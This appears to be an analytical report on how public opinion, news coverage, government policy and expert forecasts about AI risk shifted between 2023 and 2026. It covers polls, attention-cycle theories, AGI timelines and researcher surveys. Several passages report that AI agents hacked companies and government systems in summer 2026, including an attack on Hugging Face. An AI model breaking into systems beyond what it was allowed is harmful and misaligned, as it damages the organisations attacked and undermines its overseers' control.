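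Differences between these polls could explain why concern appears to peak in spring and then fade just as the hacking began. Fox News asked registered voters whether AI was moving too "quickly", while the others asked adults whether it was moving too "fast". YouGov recruits from people who sign up to take its surveys, while AP-NORC and Fox News use other methods. Any of these differences could shift the results by several points.

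Answer options can matter even more. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes an October poll in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, with no middle answer offered. Pew's June survey offered a middle answer, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. A reader who took both polls as measures of how many Americans like AI would conclude that its popularity had more than quadrupled over a summer of hacking scandals.

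Answers to questions about human extinction vary just as widely. The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters in early summer and published the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The table shows that poll's result beside three later ones.

| Poll in 2026 | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% of voters |
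| Quinnipiac, September | They are somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% of adults |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 30 September–5 October | AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% of voters |
| ABC News, 9–13 October | The growth of AI carries a high risk of human extinction | 33% of adults |

The polls asked different questions, so their figures don't show concern rising sharply and then falling almost all the way back within weeks. The two lower figures come from questions about whether extinction is likely or the risk is high, and the two higher ones from questions about whether it could happen. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were, but Roser takes its 73% as the share who believe that AI could threaten human survival. Some of the 25% who were not very concerned may also have thought it possible.

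The polls agree more when their questions are similar. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using AI to harm others. When Quinnipiac asked which of the two concerned people more, 52% chose people using AI to harm others and 33% chose AI acting on its own.

The date a survey is reported can also mislead readers. News outlets covered the Chapman survey in November 2026, but its interviews had finished on 21 April, so the answers could not have been a reaction to that summer's incidents.

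Polls that accept anyone who signs up could exaggerate belief in extinction by AI, because they can pick up many careless or joking answers. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a panel it had recruited at random, only 3% did. Roser left such polls out of his comparison.

### Believing in extinction and voting on rent

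The Argument's poll also asked voters for their two most important issues. Only 6% named AI, although 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. The magazine reports that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. Only about 2% both named AI and thought extinction likely, so about two-thirds of those who named AI didn't think extinction was likely. They presumably cared more about other issues, such as jobs or data centers.

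The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" is stronger than the figures support. A voter may care a great deal about AI and still put her rent and health insurance first, particularly if she thinks no candidate can do much about AI. She may also expect extinction in 300 years, since the result gives no date. Or she may not really believe that extinction is likely. Giving that answer to a pollster has no consequences, and people who feel uneasy about AI may agree with almost any gloomy statement about it. The Harvard newcomers' estimates changed easily, which would fit that explanation.

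Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. He cites abortion, where polls gave little warning of how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans. The incidents of the following months were only a partial test of his view, because the AI agents broke into companies and government systems, and few voters would have noticed any effect on themselves.

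Polls about which issues matter to voters can also show false trends. In the poll after the midterms mentioned earlier, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, about nine times the share who chose AI in The Argument's June poll. But The Argument let voters choose only two issues, while the later poll let them call any number important. The later poll also included data centers, which people can oppose because of noise and electricity bills without worrying about rogue AI. The two results therefore don't show that AI became nine times as important to voters.

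Voters can rank AI high as a threat but lower as a reason to vote. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 60% said the same of illegal immigration. Yet in the poll after the midterms, immigration enforcement outranked AI.

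## Why attention and policy move in bursts

Pew's main measure of American concern about AI barely moved between 2023 and 2026, but government policy changed a great deal. President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety, Trump cancelled it less than fifteen months later, and in November 2026 California sued OpenAI. Three theories that predate chatbots help explain how policy can change abruptly while opinion stays fairly steady.

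### The issue-attention cycle

Around 1970, Americans became alarmed about pollution much faster than pollution got worse. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that most apparent crises in American domestic life work this way, with public interest rising and then giving way to boredom, only loosely connected to real conditions. He divided this "issue-attention cycle" into five stages, and Thingfinder's blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reprints his account of them.

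In the first stage, the problem exists and may worry some experts, but the public hardly notices it. Then a dramatic series of events, such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967, alarms the public. In this second stage, people are also euphoric because they believe politicians' promises of a quick solution. In the third stage, people realise what a solution would require. Often, much of this is sacrifice by those who benefit from the problem. Cars cause smog, for example, but millions of people want to drive.

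Interest declines in the fourth stage. Some people get discouraged, others find the subject too threatening to think about, and the rest are bored. By then, a newer issue is usually reaching its own second stage. In the fifth stage, the old problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but agencies and programmes created in the second stage almost always survive. When Downs wrote, poverty had faded as a national issue, but the Office of Economic Opportunity, founded for the "War on Poverty", was still running.

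Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if most people didn't suffer from it, if its causes benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it wasn't, or was no longer, exciting in itself. Thingfinder points out that in Gallup's surveys of the country's most important problem, the economy is a permanent concern while other issues come and go. The first condition would explain this, since almost everyone feels a recession. It also suggests that if many people start losing work to AI, job loss will hold public attention longer than the risk of extinction.

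The years from 2023 to 2025 fit the cycle fairly well. Alarm rose in the spring of 2023, promises followed at that autumn's summit, and by 2025 politicians were talking more about the cost of holding back a profitable industry. But Downs also thought conditions were usually far worse before the public noticed a problem than afterwards. With AI the reverse is more likely, because AI agents could do much more damage in 2026 than in 2022. The return of alarm in 2026 was also too large to call an occasional revival. Because the stages can last any length of time, almost any rise and fall in attention can be made to fit them after the fact.

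### Social amplification of risk

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant will probably never kill anyone. But it led to stricter regulation, more public opposition to nuclear power and huge costs for the plant's owner. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why a small accident can have such large effects. It compares society to a stereo receiver, which strengthens some signals and weakens others.

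In their account, information about a danger passes through "stations", including scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends. Each station ignores some of the information, interprets the rest and passes on a changed message. Four features of the information affect how much the alarm grows: its volume, how much experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what it symbolises. Dispute probably has the least obvious effect. If experts argue in public about a danger that people already fear, people may conclude that nobody understands it and worry more, even if half of the experts are reassuring. The 2023 argument over extinction from AI may have had this effect.

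An event also causes more alarm if it seems to be a sign of worse to come. Kasperson and colleagues contrast a train wreck, which may kill many people but have little wider effect, with a small accident at a nuclear reactor. Trains are familiar, but the reactor accident may mean that its operators aren't in control. This reaction is compatible with Bayes' rule, because someone who knows little about a danger should learn more from each new event. The attack on Hugging Face was more like the reactor accident, because it made people wonder whether AI companies could contain their own products. A human hacker might have done similar damage without raising that doubt.

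Effects can spread well beyond the original event. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers were pleased at first, but consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than 25%.

Alarm can even increase the danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although these are by far the riskiest phases of running a reactor. Alarm can also distort experts' priorities. In 1984, when the public was intensely worried about contaminated food and water, America's Environmental Protection Agency studied the fumigant ethylene dibromide. The agency concentrated on exposure through food and water, although it knew that emissions from leaded petrol were another significant source.

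Society can also play down a danger. Kasperson and colleagues list smoking, driving without seat belts, radon gas in houses, and natural poisons in peanut butter as serious hazards that the public took too little interest in.

They reject the idea that there is a "true" risk which society distorts, partly because the public's response helps determine how much harm occurs. This conflicts with the models of belief earlier in this report, which require a true level of danger. But even if responses change the danger, one can still ask how large it is at a given moment.

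The framework describes alarms better than it predicts them, and Kasperson and colleagues said they didn't yet have a full theory. Experiments support one part of the framework. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe a study in which a message about a controversial topic passed from person to person and changed in ways that amplified the risk.

### Long stability and sudden change

Governments, like people, can attend to only a few things at once. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) use this limit to explain why most policies barely change for years and then change a lot. Their theory is called punctuated equilibrium.

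Groups of specialists, such as officials, lobbyists and the legislators on a particular committee, handle thousands of issues at the same time, mostly out of public view. An interest that dominates such a group has a "policy monopoly". An attractive public image of the policy protects the monopoly by giving outsiders no reason to interfere. Pressure for change then produces only small adjustments.

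Congress and the president can handle only a few prominent issues at a time. If an issue's image changes, outsiders become interested in it, and most of them want change. Press coverage attracts politicians, whose hearings attract more coverage. A minor event can then have a large effect. Baumgartner and colleagues compare the process to dropping sand on a pile, where a grain usually does nothing but occasionally starts a landslide. The size of a policy change therefore doesn't reliably indicate the size of the event that triggered it.

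Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of crime policy in the late 1960s. Press coverage of crime, congressional hearings and the share of Americans who called crime the country's most important problem rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Crime was rising, but the researchers think the public's growing insecurity mattered more. They can't say whether the press, the public or Congress moved first, because each influenced the others.

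Enthusiasm can shape policy as much as fear does. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their book that set out the theory, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) recall that Americans in 1955 expected nuclear power to be "too cheap to meter". Twenty years later, Americans were just as sure that it was dangerous. Both views had some basis, but public attention tends to focus on one side of an issue at a time. AI is also seen both as a source of wealth and as a source of danger, and a politician can switch from one view to the other without learning anything new about AI.

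Downs emphasised how quickly people lose interest, but Baumgartner and Jones emphasised how much can change before they do. A short burst of attention can create an institution that shapes policy for decades. Some kinds of government action respond to public priorities more easily than others. A hearing needs little more than a willing committee chair, while an American law usually needs the approval of both houses of Congress and the president. In the 2006 essays, these obstacles account for most of the variation in how abruptly these kinds of action change.

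### What a threshold does to a small swing

The worked example in the second section can show how steady conditions produce bursts of policy. The true risk stays at 10%, but the learner thinks it may drift, so noisy monthly news keeps moving her estimate. Her estimate in log-odds averages −2.197, with a standard deviation of 0.315.

Now suppose she runs a government that takes action only when she puts the risk above 15%, which is −1.735 in log-odds. The gap between the average and the threshold is

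(−1.735 + 2.197)/0.315 ≈ 1.47 standard deviations

A bell curve has 7.1% of its area beyond that point, so she acts in about 7% of months. A month of action has a 55% chance of being followed by another, compared with 7% if those months came at random, because 82% of any disturbance to her belief carries over to the next month. Her government therefore acts in short spells separated by long periods of doing nothing. On average, a new spell begins about every 31 months and lasts 2.2 months.

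Small changes to the example make a large difference to how often the government acts.

| Situation | Share of months with action |
|---|---|
| The worked example | 7% |
| The learner thinks the news has a quarter of its real noise variance | 15% |
| The true risk is 13% instead of 10% | 30% |
| The threshold is 20% instead of 15% | 0.5% |
| The government follows the average belief of 1,000 people who share half of their noise variance | 2% |
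| The same, but they share only a fifth of it | 0.05% |

The learner's beliefs vary about 40% more in the second row than in the first, but she acts twice as often. In the last row, the government acts in about one of every 1,900 months. A government that followed average public belief would seldom act on noise alone unless most people had misread the same news. A few officials who all read the same briefing could make it act on noise much more often.

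The third row shows why a burst of policy isn't proof of panic. A real rise in the danger from 10% to 13% would be hard to detect in opinion polls, but it would make the government act four times as often.

If every spell of action created an agency and nobody ever abolished one, the country would have about four new agencies after ten years, even though the risk had never changed. A growing list of institutions is therefore weak evidence of growing danger. Real governments don't have a single fixed threshold, and they weigh cost and popularity as well as risk.

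### News and searches

News coverage of AI jumped suddenly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before the release and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. They call this a tenfold increase in their abstract, but the monthly averages show a 6.4-fold increase.

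Some of the rise may come from how the articles were collected. Ryazanov and colleagues found them through Google, which may favour recent pages, although they doubt that this makes much difference. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from the first six months, which could mean that Fox ignored AI until ChatGPT appeared or that Google was worse at finding its older articles.

The share of AI articles with at least one phrase about danger also rose, from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the number of such articles rose from about 50 a month to 377. If the share had stayed the same, there would still have been about 317 a month, so roughly four-fifths of the increase came from the growth in AI coverage generally. A reader could easily have felt surrounded by warnings mainly because there were so many more articles about AI.

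A closer reading shows a bigger change in tone. Two people read 200 sentences from each period that contained language about danger. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% and 31% of the sentences from the first period, and in 64% and 67.5% of those from the second. Much of the change came from specific worries such as fraud and cheating in exams, but vague warnings about AI also roughly doubled. The articles stop on 31 May 2023, the day after the one-sentence statement on extinction, so they can't show how long the alarm lasted.

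*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) covered a longer period, from January 2018 to November 2023. The 24,827 articles it analyzed came in spikes that coincided with major AI releases and policy debates. Their tone was mostly neutral or positive, though articles on regulation and security were more reserved. About one article in eight came from PR Newswire or Business Wire, which distribute companies' own announcements. A spike in AI news can therefore be partly advertising, and article counts are a poor measure of how worried people are.

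In Sweden, the debate about long-term danger from AI came from very few people. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, read 74 opinion pieces about AI published in leading newspapers up to October 2023. The main argument concerned long-term or existential risk in 11 pieces and short-term risks in 31, while the other 32 had no central argument about risk. Academics working alone or with other academics wrote 8 of the 11, and one mathematician accounted for 4. Politicians wrote 14 of the 74 pieces and campaign groups and other non-profits wrote 10, but none of these focused on long-term risk, nor did any piece by a computer scientist.

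There is little evidence that politicians or organised campaigns drove the debate on extinction in Swedish newspapers. But a few prolific writers can strongly affect how a country's mood appears. If one mathematician had written nothing that year, more than a third of the articles on long-term risk would not have appeared, with no change in the danger or in anyone else's opinion.

Google searches for "AI" also surged as soon as ChatGPT appeared. Searches for existential risk rose in 2023, when the public warnings came out, and later fell. People often search for a subject to find out what a warning means and may stop once they know, so the fall alone doesn't show that they had become less worried.

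Searches for "AI risk" also jumped between 5 June and 1 August 2025, and there is no agreed explanation. On 1 July the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws, and later that month Trump published a plan to speed up AI development. Companies were also preparing for European rules on general-purpose AI models that took effect on 2 August, so some searches might have come from compliance officers looking for risk-assessment forms rather than from people afraid of extinction. The release of GPT-5 can't be the cause, because it came out on 7 August.

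The jump could also be an artefact of the data. Google Trends estimates a phrase's share of searches from a sample, then scales the results so that the highest point is 100. For a rare phrase, a small number of automated searches or a change in how Google processes the data could produce a large jump. If "credit risk" and other unrelated phrases jumped in the same weeks, the cause was probably technical. If visits to Wikipedia's pages on AI safety rose too, people were probably more interested in the subject. Until someone has ruled out a technical cause, the jump shouldn't count as a rise in public attention.

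By September 2026 attention was high. In an Ipsos poll, most Americans said they had followed the AI companies' calls for a slowdown. People often exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but even half that share would be high for a debate among technology executives.

### What governments did, and what lasted

Governments reacted quickly to alarm about AI in 2023. In July, seven American companies made voluntary safety promises to the White House. In October, President Biden's executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of safety tests. Days later, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute that same week.

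Policy work continued after the public debate cooled. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed further voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. The European Union's AI Act came into force that August. California's legislature then passed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes, but the governor vetoed it in September.

The change of tone was clearest in early 2025. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. At the next AI summit, in Paris in February, Vice-President Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and Britain and the United States refused to sign the final declaration. A few days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for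 AI Standards and Innovation.

| Created or proposed | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|
| Voluntary promises to the White House, July 2023 | More companies made similar promises in Seoul in May 2024 |
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| International summits, from November 2023 | They continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, but the word "safety" disappeared from their title |
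| British and American safety institutes, November 2023 | Both governments renamed them in 2025, and both institutes went on testing models |
| European Union's AI Act, in force August 2024 | Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 |
| California's first safety bill, 2024 | The governor vetoed it, then signed a narrower law exactly a year later |

Downs expected institutions to outlast public attention, and most of these did. Biden's order is the clearest exception, because the next president could cancel it with a signature. A new name and new instructions can also change an institution a good deal without closing it, so counting the institutions that survived would miss much of what happened in 2025.

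California's law is hard to explain if governments act only when the public is alarmed. The governor signed it in September 2025, when many people thought AI progress was stalling. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Baumgartner and colleagues can explain a modest law like this as the work of specialists who stayed on the issue after others had lost interest. The veto had also led the sponsors to write a bill the governor would accept.

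Policy activity rose again after the incidents of summer 2026, and the actions came in roughly the order the theory of obstacles would predict. An agency can publish a report, and a state can file a lawsuit, faster than Congress can pass a law. An Indian agency published a report in October and California filed a lawsuit in November, but the federal FRONTIER Act was still a bill at the end of November.

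### Elections and China

Trump's election explains part of the turn in 2025. Biden was very unlikely to revoke his own order, and the new administration showed its hostility to safety regulation in Paris. But the public debate had cooled well before the vote in November 2024, so the election can't have started the decline.

The election explains even less in Britain. Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. In government, it delayed the promised bill and renamed the safety institute. Its strong desire for economic growth and good relations with Washington explains these decisions better than the change of party does. The American election may have affected British AI policy more than Britain's own did.

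Fear of losing to China is also only a partial explanation. The United States and China were already competing in AI when both signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, so competition alone can't account for the later change. The race looked closer after 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that nearly matched the best American reasoning models. This gave politicians a vivid reason to think that safety rules might make America lose its lead. But Trump took office the same day, so it is impossible to tell from the timing alone whether his arrival or R1's release did more to set the tone in Paris three weeks later.

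The incidents of summer 2026 explain that year's new policy activity on AI safety much better than elections and rivalry with China do. Trump was still president and China was still a rival, so if those had been the main causes all along, policy attention should have stayed low. The midterm elections may have helped, since politicians had a reason to show concern about a subject most voters disliked, but California's lawsuit and safety proposals came after polling day.

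### Technology panic or late response

In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen called fear of AI a moral panic. He divided its promoters into "Baptists", who sincerely believed AI was dangerous, and "bootleggers", who would profit from regulation. The names come from Prohibition, which both preachers and smugglers had reason to support. Andreessen's own large investments in technology companies gave him a reason to oppose regulation, though this doesn't show that his argument is wrong.

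Sweden had a similar dispute a few months earlier. On 18 February 2023 the newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten* printed an article accusing AI companies of playing Russian roulette with humanity. Six days later it printed another, whose title said that scare stories about AI were hiding the real problems. Moa Johansson, who co-wrote the second article, later worked on the study by Bruinsma and colleagues. They disclosed this and had someone else classify her articles.

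There is a fairly good case for calling the concern about AI in the spring of 2023 a panic. Most of the arguments about extinction were old, a few people made many of them, and coverage of every aspect of AI had just increased sharply. Kuran and Sunstein's theory of availability cascades, in which repetition makes a danger seem more plausible, would predict much the same pattern. But the public had also just learned that computers could write, which was a good reason to pay attention to old warnings about what computers might do next.

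Those who see a burst of concern as a late response to a real danger can point out that the press also plays down technological dangers. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a study that argued that mainstream Canadian news media were reluctant to cover controversies about AI because the country wanted to promote its AI industry. Companies and enthusiastic officials can keep a danger out of public view for years. Baumgartner and Jones describe how the image of smoking changed from glamorous to dirty and unhealthy in about three decades. Tobacco was just as deadly before its image changed, and the campaigners who helped to change it were right about the danger.

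The presence of campaigners therefore doesn't show whether an alarm is justified. It is more useful to ask whether the alarm would have happened without them, and the answer may differ between 2023 and 2026. The 2023 alarm mostly began with people arguing that something terrible could happen, while much of the news in 2026 came from companies admitting what their own models had done. Some companies may benefit from seeming both powerful and honest, but Google admitted Gemini's hacking only when a newspaper asked about it.

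## How experts and forecasters changed their minds

People who study AI closely often publish dates and probabilities, so it is easier to see when and why they change their minds than it is with voters or politicians. Most of their published changes concern when advanced AI will arrive rather than how dangerous it will be, and the two questions are easy to confuse. When Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his dates back, *The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", although he had not revised the chance of destruction. A later date reduces the danger only if people use the extra time well, or if the delay is evidence that AI will be easier to control.

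### Three turns in timelines

Expectations about when AGI would arrive reversed direction twice in 2025 and 2026. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, recorded on 29 January, Wiblin (2026) tried to explain why people had first shortened their timelines and then lengthened them. Opinion had turned again by the time he published it, and he recorded a second account on 3 July.

The first shift in opinion began with OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, in late 2024. OpenAI had trained them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training reinforces what it did on the successful attempts. This works best in maths and coding, where a computer can check the answer. Many people in the industry hoped the new skill would carry over to less clearly defined work, because training chatbots to follow instructions had carried over surprisingly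 well to new tasks. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who is usually more cautious, thought AGI was probably three to five years away.

*AI 2027*, a story in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and rapidly improves itself, then reached a huge audience. According to Wiblin, its authors expected an AI that could outperform the best programmers to arrive about a year and a half later than it does in the story.

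In the second half of 2025, timelines lengthened. The reasoning models had become much better at maths and code but still couldn't reliably book a flight. More than two-thirds of their improvement also seemed to have come from letting them think for longer. The world had enough chips to increase thinking time from nothing to a minute, but not from one minute to a hundred. Reinforcement learning also looked inefficient, because a model might write hundreds of pages on a problem and learn only whether its final answer was right. The researcher Toby Ord estimated that this kind of training might be a millionth as efficient, per unit of computing, as the older method of learning to predict the next word.

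Timelines shortened again from December 2025, after programmers found that Claude Opus 4.5 could finish substantial projects alone. By July, Wiblin counted five reasons to expect AGI sooner. Useful agents had arrived early, AI companies' revenue had grown faster than almost anyone expected, and Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its own research. A much larger model, Mythos, had brought capabilities about three months ahead of schedule, and long thinking cost less than he had feared. The main counterevidence was that AI was still bad at messy jobs. An AI managing a café in Stockholm, for example, spent $16,000 of its $18,000 in two months and sometimes forgot to order the food.

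The table sorts the reasons for each change of view, though some could go in another column. For example, Altman's confidence may have reflected unpublished results as well as mood.

| Turn | New results | Old arguments heard again | Mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter, late 2024 to early 2025 | Reasoning models solved problems that had defeated earlier models | AI that does AI research could improve itself ever faster | Bold predictions by company heads; the popularity of *AI 2027* |
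| Longer, second half of 2025 | Reasoning skills spread less than hoped; longer thinking and reinforcement learning looked costly | AI doesn't learn on the job as people do; coding is only part of AI research; improvements get harder to find | Disappointment with GPT-5; a series of sceptical podcast interviews |
| Shorter, from December 2025 | Useful agents; revenue; faster research at Anthropic; Mythos; cheaper thinking | Few new hearings, but less attention to the old objections | Programmers' enthusiasm on social media |

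All three turns were partly responses to new results, but one of the results that led people to lengthen their timelines in 2025 was noisier than they thought. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later found that as AI completed longer tasks, the cost stayed at around 3% of what a human would charge. The models' reasoning had grown longer mostly because people were giving them bigger tasks. Wiblin then withdrew much of his earlier argument that progress was becoming unaffordable.

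Mood better explains why people dropped their old objections. In autumn 2025 many people said that AI needed a breakthrough in continual learning, the ability to keep picking up skills on the job, before it could do significant work. Useful agents then arrived without any visible progress on it, which showed that the objection was wrong about agents. But AI might still need continual learning to replace a whole workforce, so the evidence didn't justify dropping the objection altogether.

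Ignoring all three turns would have worked fairly well, at least for 2025. Wiblin describes a study of forecasts that people with relatively short timelines made at the start of that year. On average, they were about right on how well AI would score on tests. They expected the main AI companies' yearly revenue to reach about $16 billion, but it reached about $30 billion.

### How far the dates moved

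Talk about AI changed more than most forecasts did. Wiblin calls the change in mood that winter a 180-degree turn, but he estimates that the events of early 2026 shortened his timeline by about one year. In January he said he would be shocked if AI research were fully automated in 2027, but that full automation began to seem plausible for 2029 or 2030. By July he found 2027 imaginable and 2028 plausible.

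Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has a question on when someone will announce the first general AI system. The first two readings below come from Wiblin, and the last from Metaculus's list of questions.

| Date of reading | Forecast date | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 6.5 years |
| By 29 January 2026 | November 2033 | 7.8 years |
| 26 July 2026 | October 2032 | 6.2 years |

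The date by which forecasters expected general AI moved 28 months later and then 13 months earlier. In July 2026 it was 15 months later than it had been at the start of 2025, but 19 months had passed, so forecasters thought general AI was slightly closer. It would have been accurate to report either that timelines had lengthened or that AGI was nearer than before.

A forecast date also moves slightly later as time passes without the predicted event. Suppose forecasters had given general AI a 5% chance of arriving during 2025 and about an 8% chance for each year around their median date. When 2025 ended without it, their new median would be the date at which the old forecast had reached 52.5%. That is only about four months later, so the rest of the 28-month move needs another explanation.

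Three readings are too few to show whether the forecast date first moved closer in early 2025, when excitement about reasoning models peaked. The question also requires the system to assemble a complicated model car, which goes beyond the office work that most talk of AGI is about, so better coding agents meet only part of its requirements. The July reading came just five days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so it is weak evidence of how forecasters reacted to that summer's incidents.

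The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, revised its forecast for a different reason. Its first model had left out the fact that improvements to AI get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Wiblin reports that including this in a December 2025 update lengthened the project's timelines by one to two years. The general idea was familiar long before 2025, so the team was correcting a mistake rather than responding to new information about AI. The revision was justified, but an outsider shouldn't treat it as new evidence that AI was slowing. If adding one familiar consideration can move a forecast by up to two years, the original date also deserved less trust than many readers gave it.

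Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead published another update in April 2026. They estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, compared with about every seven months until mid-2024. So this time the project had a measured result that pointed towards earlier dates.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times. Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 to correct misunderstandings about the method before the latest results came out. In the surveys, researchers estimate when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Since 2022 they have also given the probability that AI will cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, whereas in 2016 they gave the probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction.

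The dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey.

| Survey taken in | Even chance that machines outdo people at every task | Years away | Median probability of extinction or a similar disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 5% |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 10% |

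Between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, researchers' expected date moved 12 years earlier, but their median probability of disaster stayed at 5%. The next year, the date moved only five years and the median doubled. If researchers had simply thought that AI would be more dangerous if it arrived sooner, the median should have risen more in the first period. The American public became much more concerned about AI in that period, so the public and the researchers seem to have drawn different conclusions from the same events.

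The median doubled in 2024, but the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% or 10%. The median can therefore jump from 5% to 10% when the share of people answering 10% or more rises from just under half to just over half, even if few people have changed their minds. The change is also small compared with the disagreement among researchers. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of those surveyed in December 2024 gave 1% or less, and a quarter gave 25% or more.

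The latest results appeared in September 2026, amid widespread news of AI agents hacking companies. The researchers had answered 21 months earlier, so they couldn't have been reacting to that news. Their answers show that much of the concern predates the incidents, as Portfolio points out.

### What wording and samples do to the figures

Small differences in wording can change forecasts more than years of progress do. The 2024 survey gave a date of 2042 for machines outdoing people at every task, but 2098 for all occupations becoming fully automatable. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates ought to be fairly close. The 56-year gap between them is about three times the total change in the main forecast since 2016. The date for occupations has also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the next one and then 2098, so the trend towards earlier dates doesn't depend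 on one wording.

Turning the answers into a single date also takes judgement. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gave only three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts have to fit a curve to each set of three and then combine the curves. If someone gives a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050, their estimate for 2090 depends largely on which curve the analysts choose.

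Questions about danger have the same problem. In the 2023 survey, the median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 5%. When the question covered only cases caused by people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%, even though the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one. Mentioning loss of control probably helped people imagine how a disaster could happen. The difference between these two medians is as large as the whole change between 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

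The definition of a catastrophe can make an even larger difference. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within about five years at 10% or more, on average, for 18 of 24 risks. The level below "catastrophic" was "severe", which ended at a million deaths or $10 billion in financial losses, so a disaster could apparently count as catastrophic without threatening humanity. These estimates are therefore not necessarily more alarming than a 10% chance of extinction with no deadline, although they seem to be.

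Survey results also depend on who answers. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues instead of two, and about four times as many took part as in 2022. Some of the 12-year change in 2023 may therefore come from asking a different group. In the latest survey, the response rate was 10%, and 1,580 respondents remained after the organisers removed people invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from.

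Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint, which Hoes and Gilardi tested, that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. If worried researchers are more willing to answer a survey about AI's future, the results will overstate the field's concern. The organisers of the 2023 survey checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. However, they could compare groups by traits such as career and location, but not by how worried people were before they were invited.

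Kestin and Soares adapted their question for the Harvard talk from the 2023 survey. Their audience's median answer before the talk was 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed. The timing and some of the wording differed, but much of the gap probably came from who had chosen to attend.

Survey estimates of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive have moved later and then earlier again. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey from 2012–13 in which the median date was between 2040 and 2050. The experts surveyed also put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. The AI Impacts survey of 2016 gave a later date, and the one of December 2024 returned to the same decade as the 2012–13 survey. The surveys asked different groups differently worded questions, so the shifts may not reflect any change of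 mind.

Surveys of the same profession can also differ because one measures how likely respondents think a risk is and another measures which risks are most on their minds. Portfolio mentions a study of over 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could give any answer. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may spend more time worrying about false information, which 83% of researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey considered a substantial or extreme concern.

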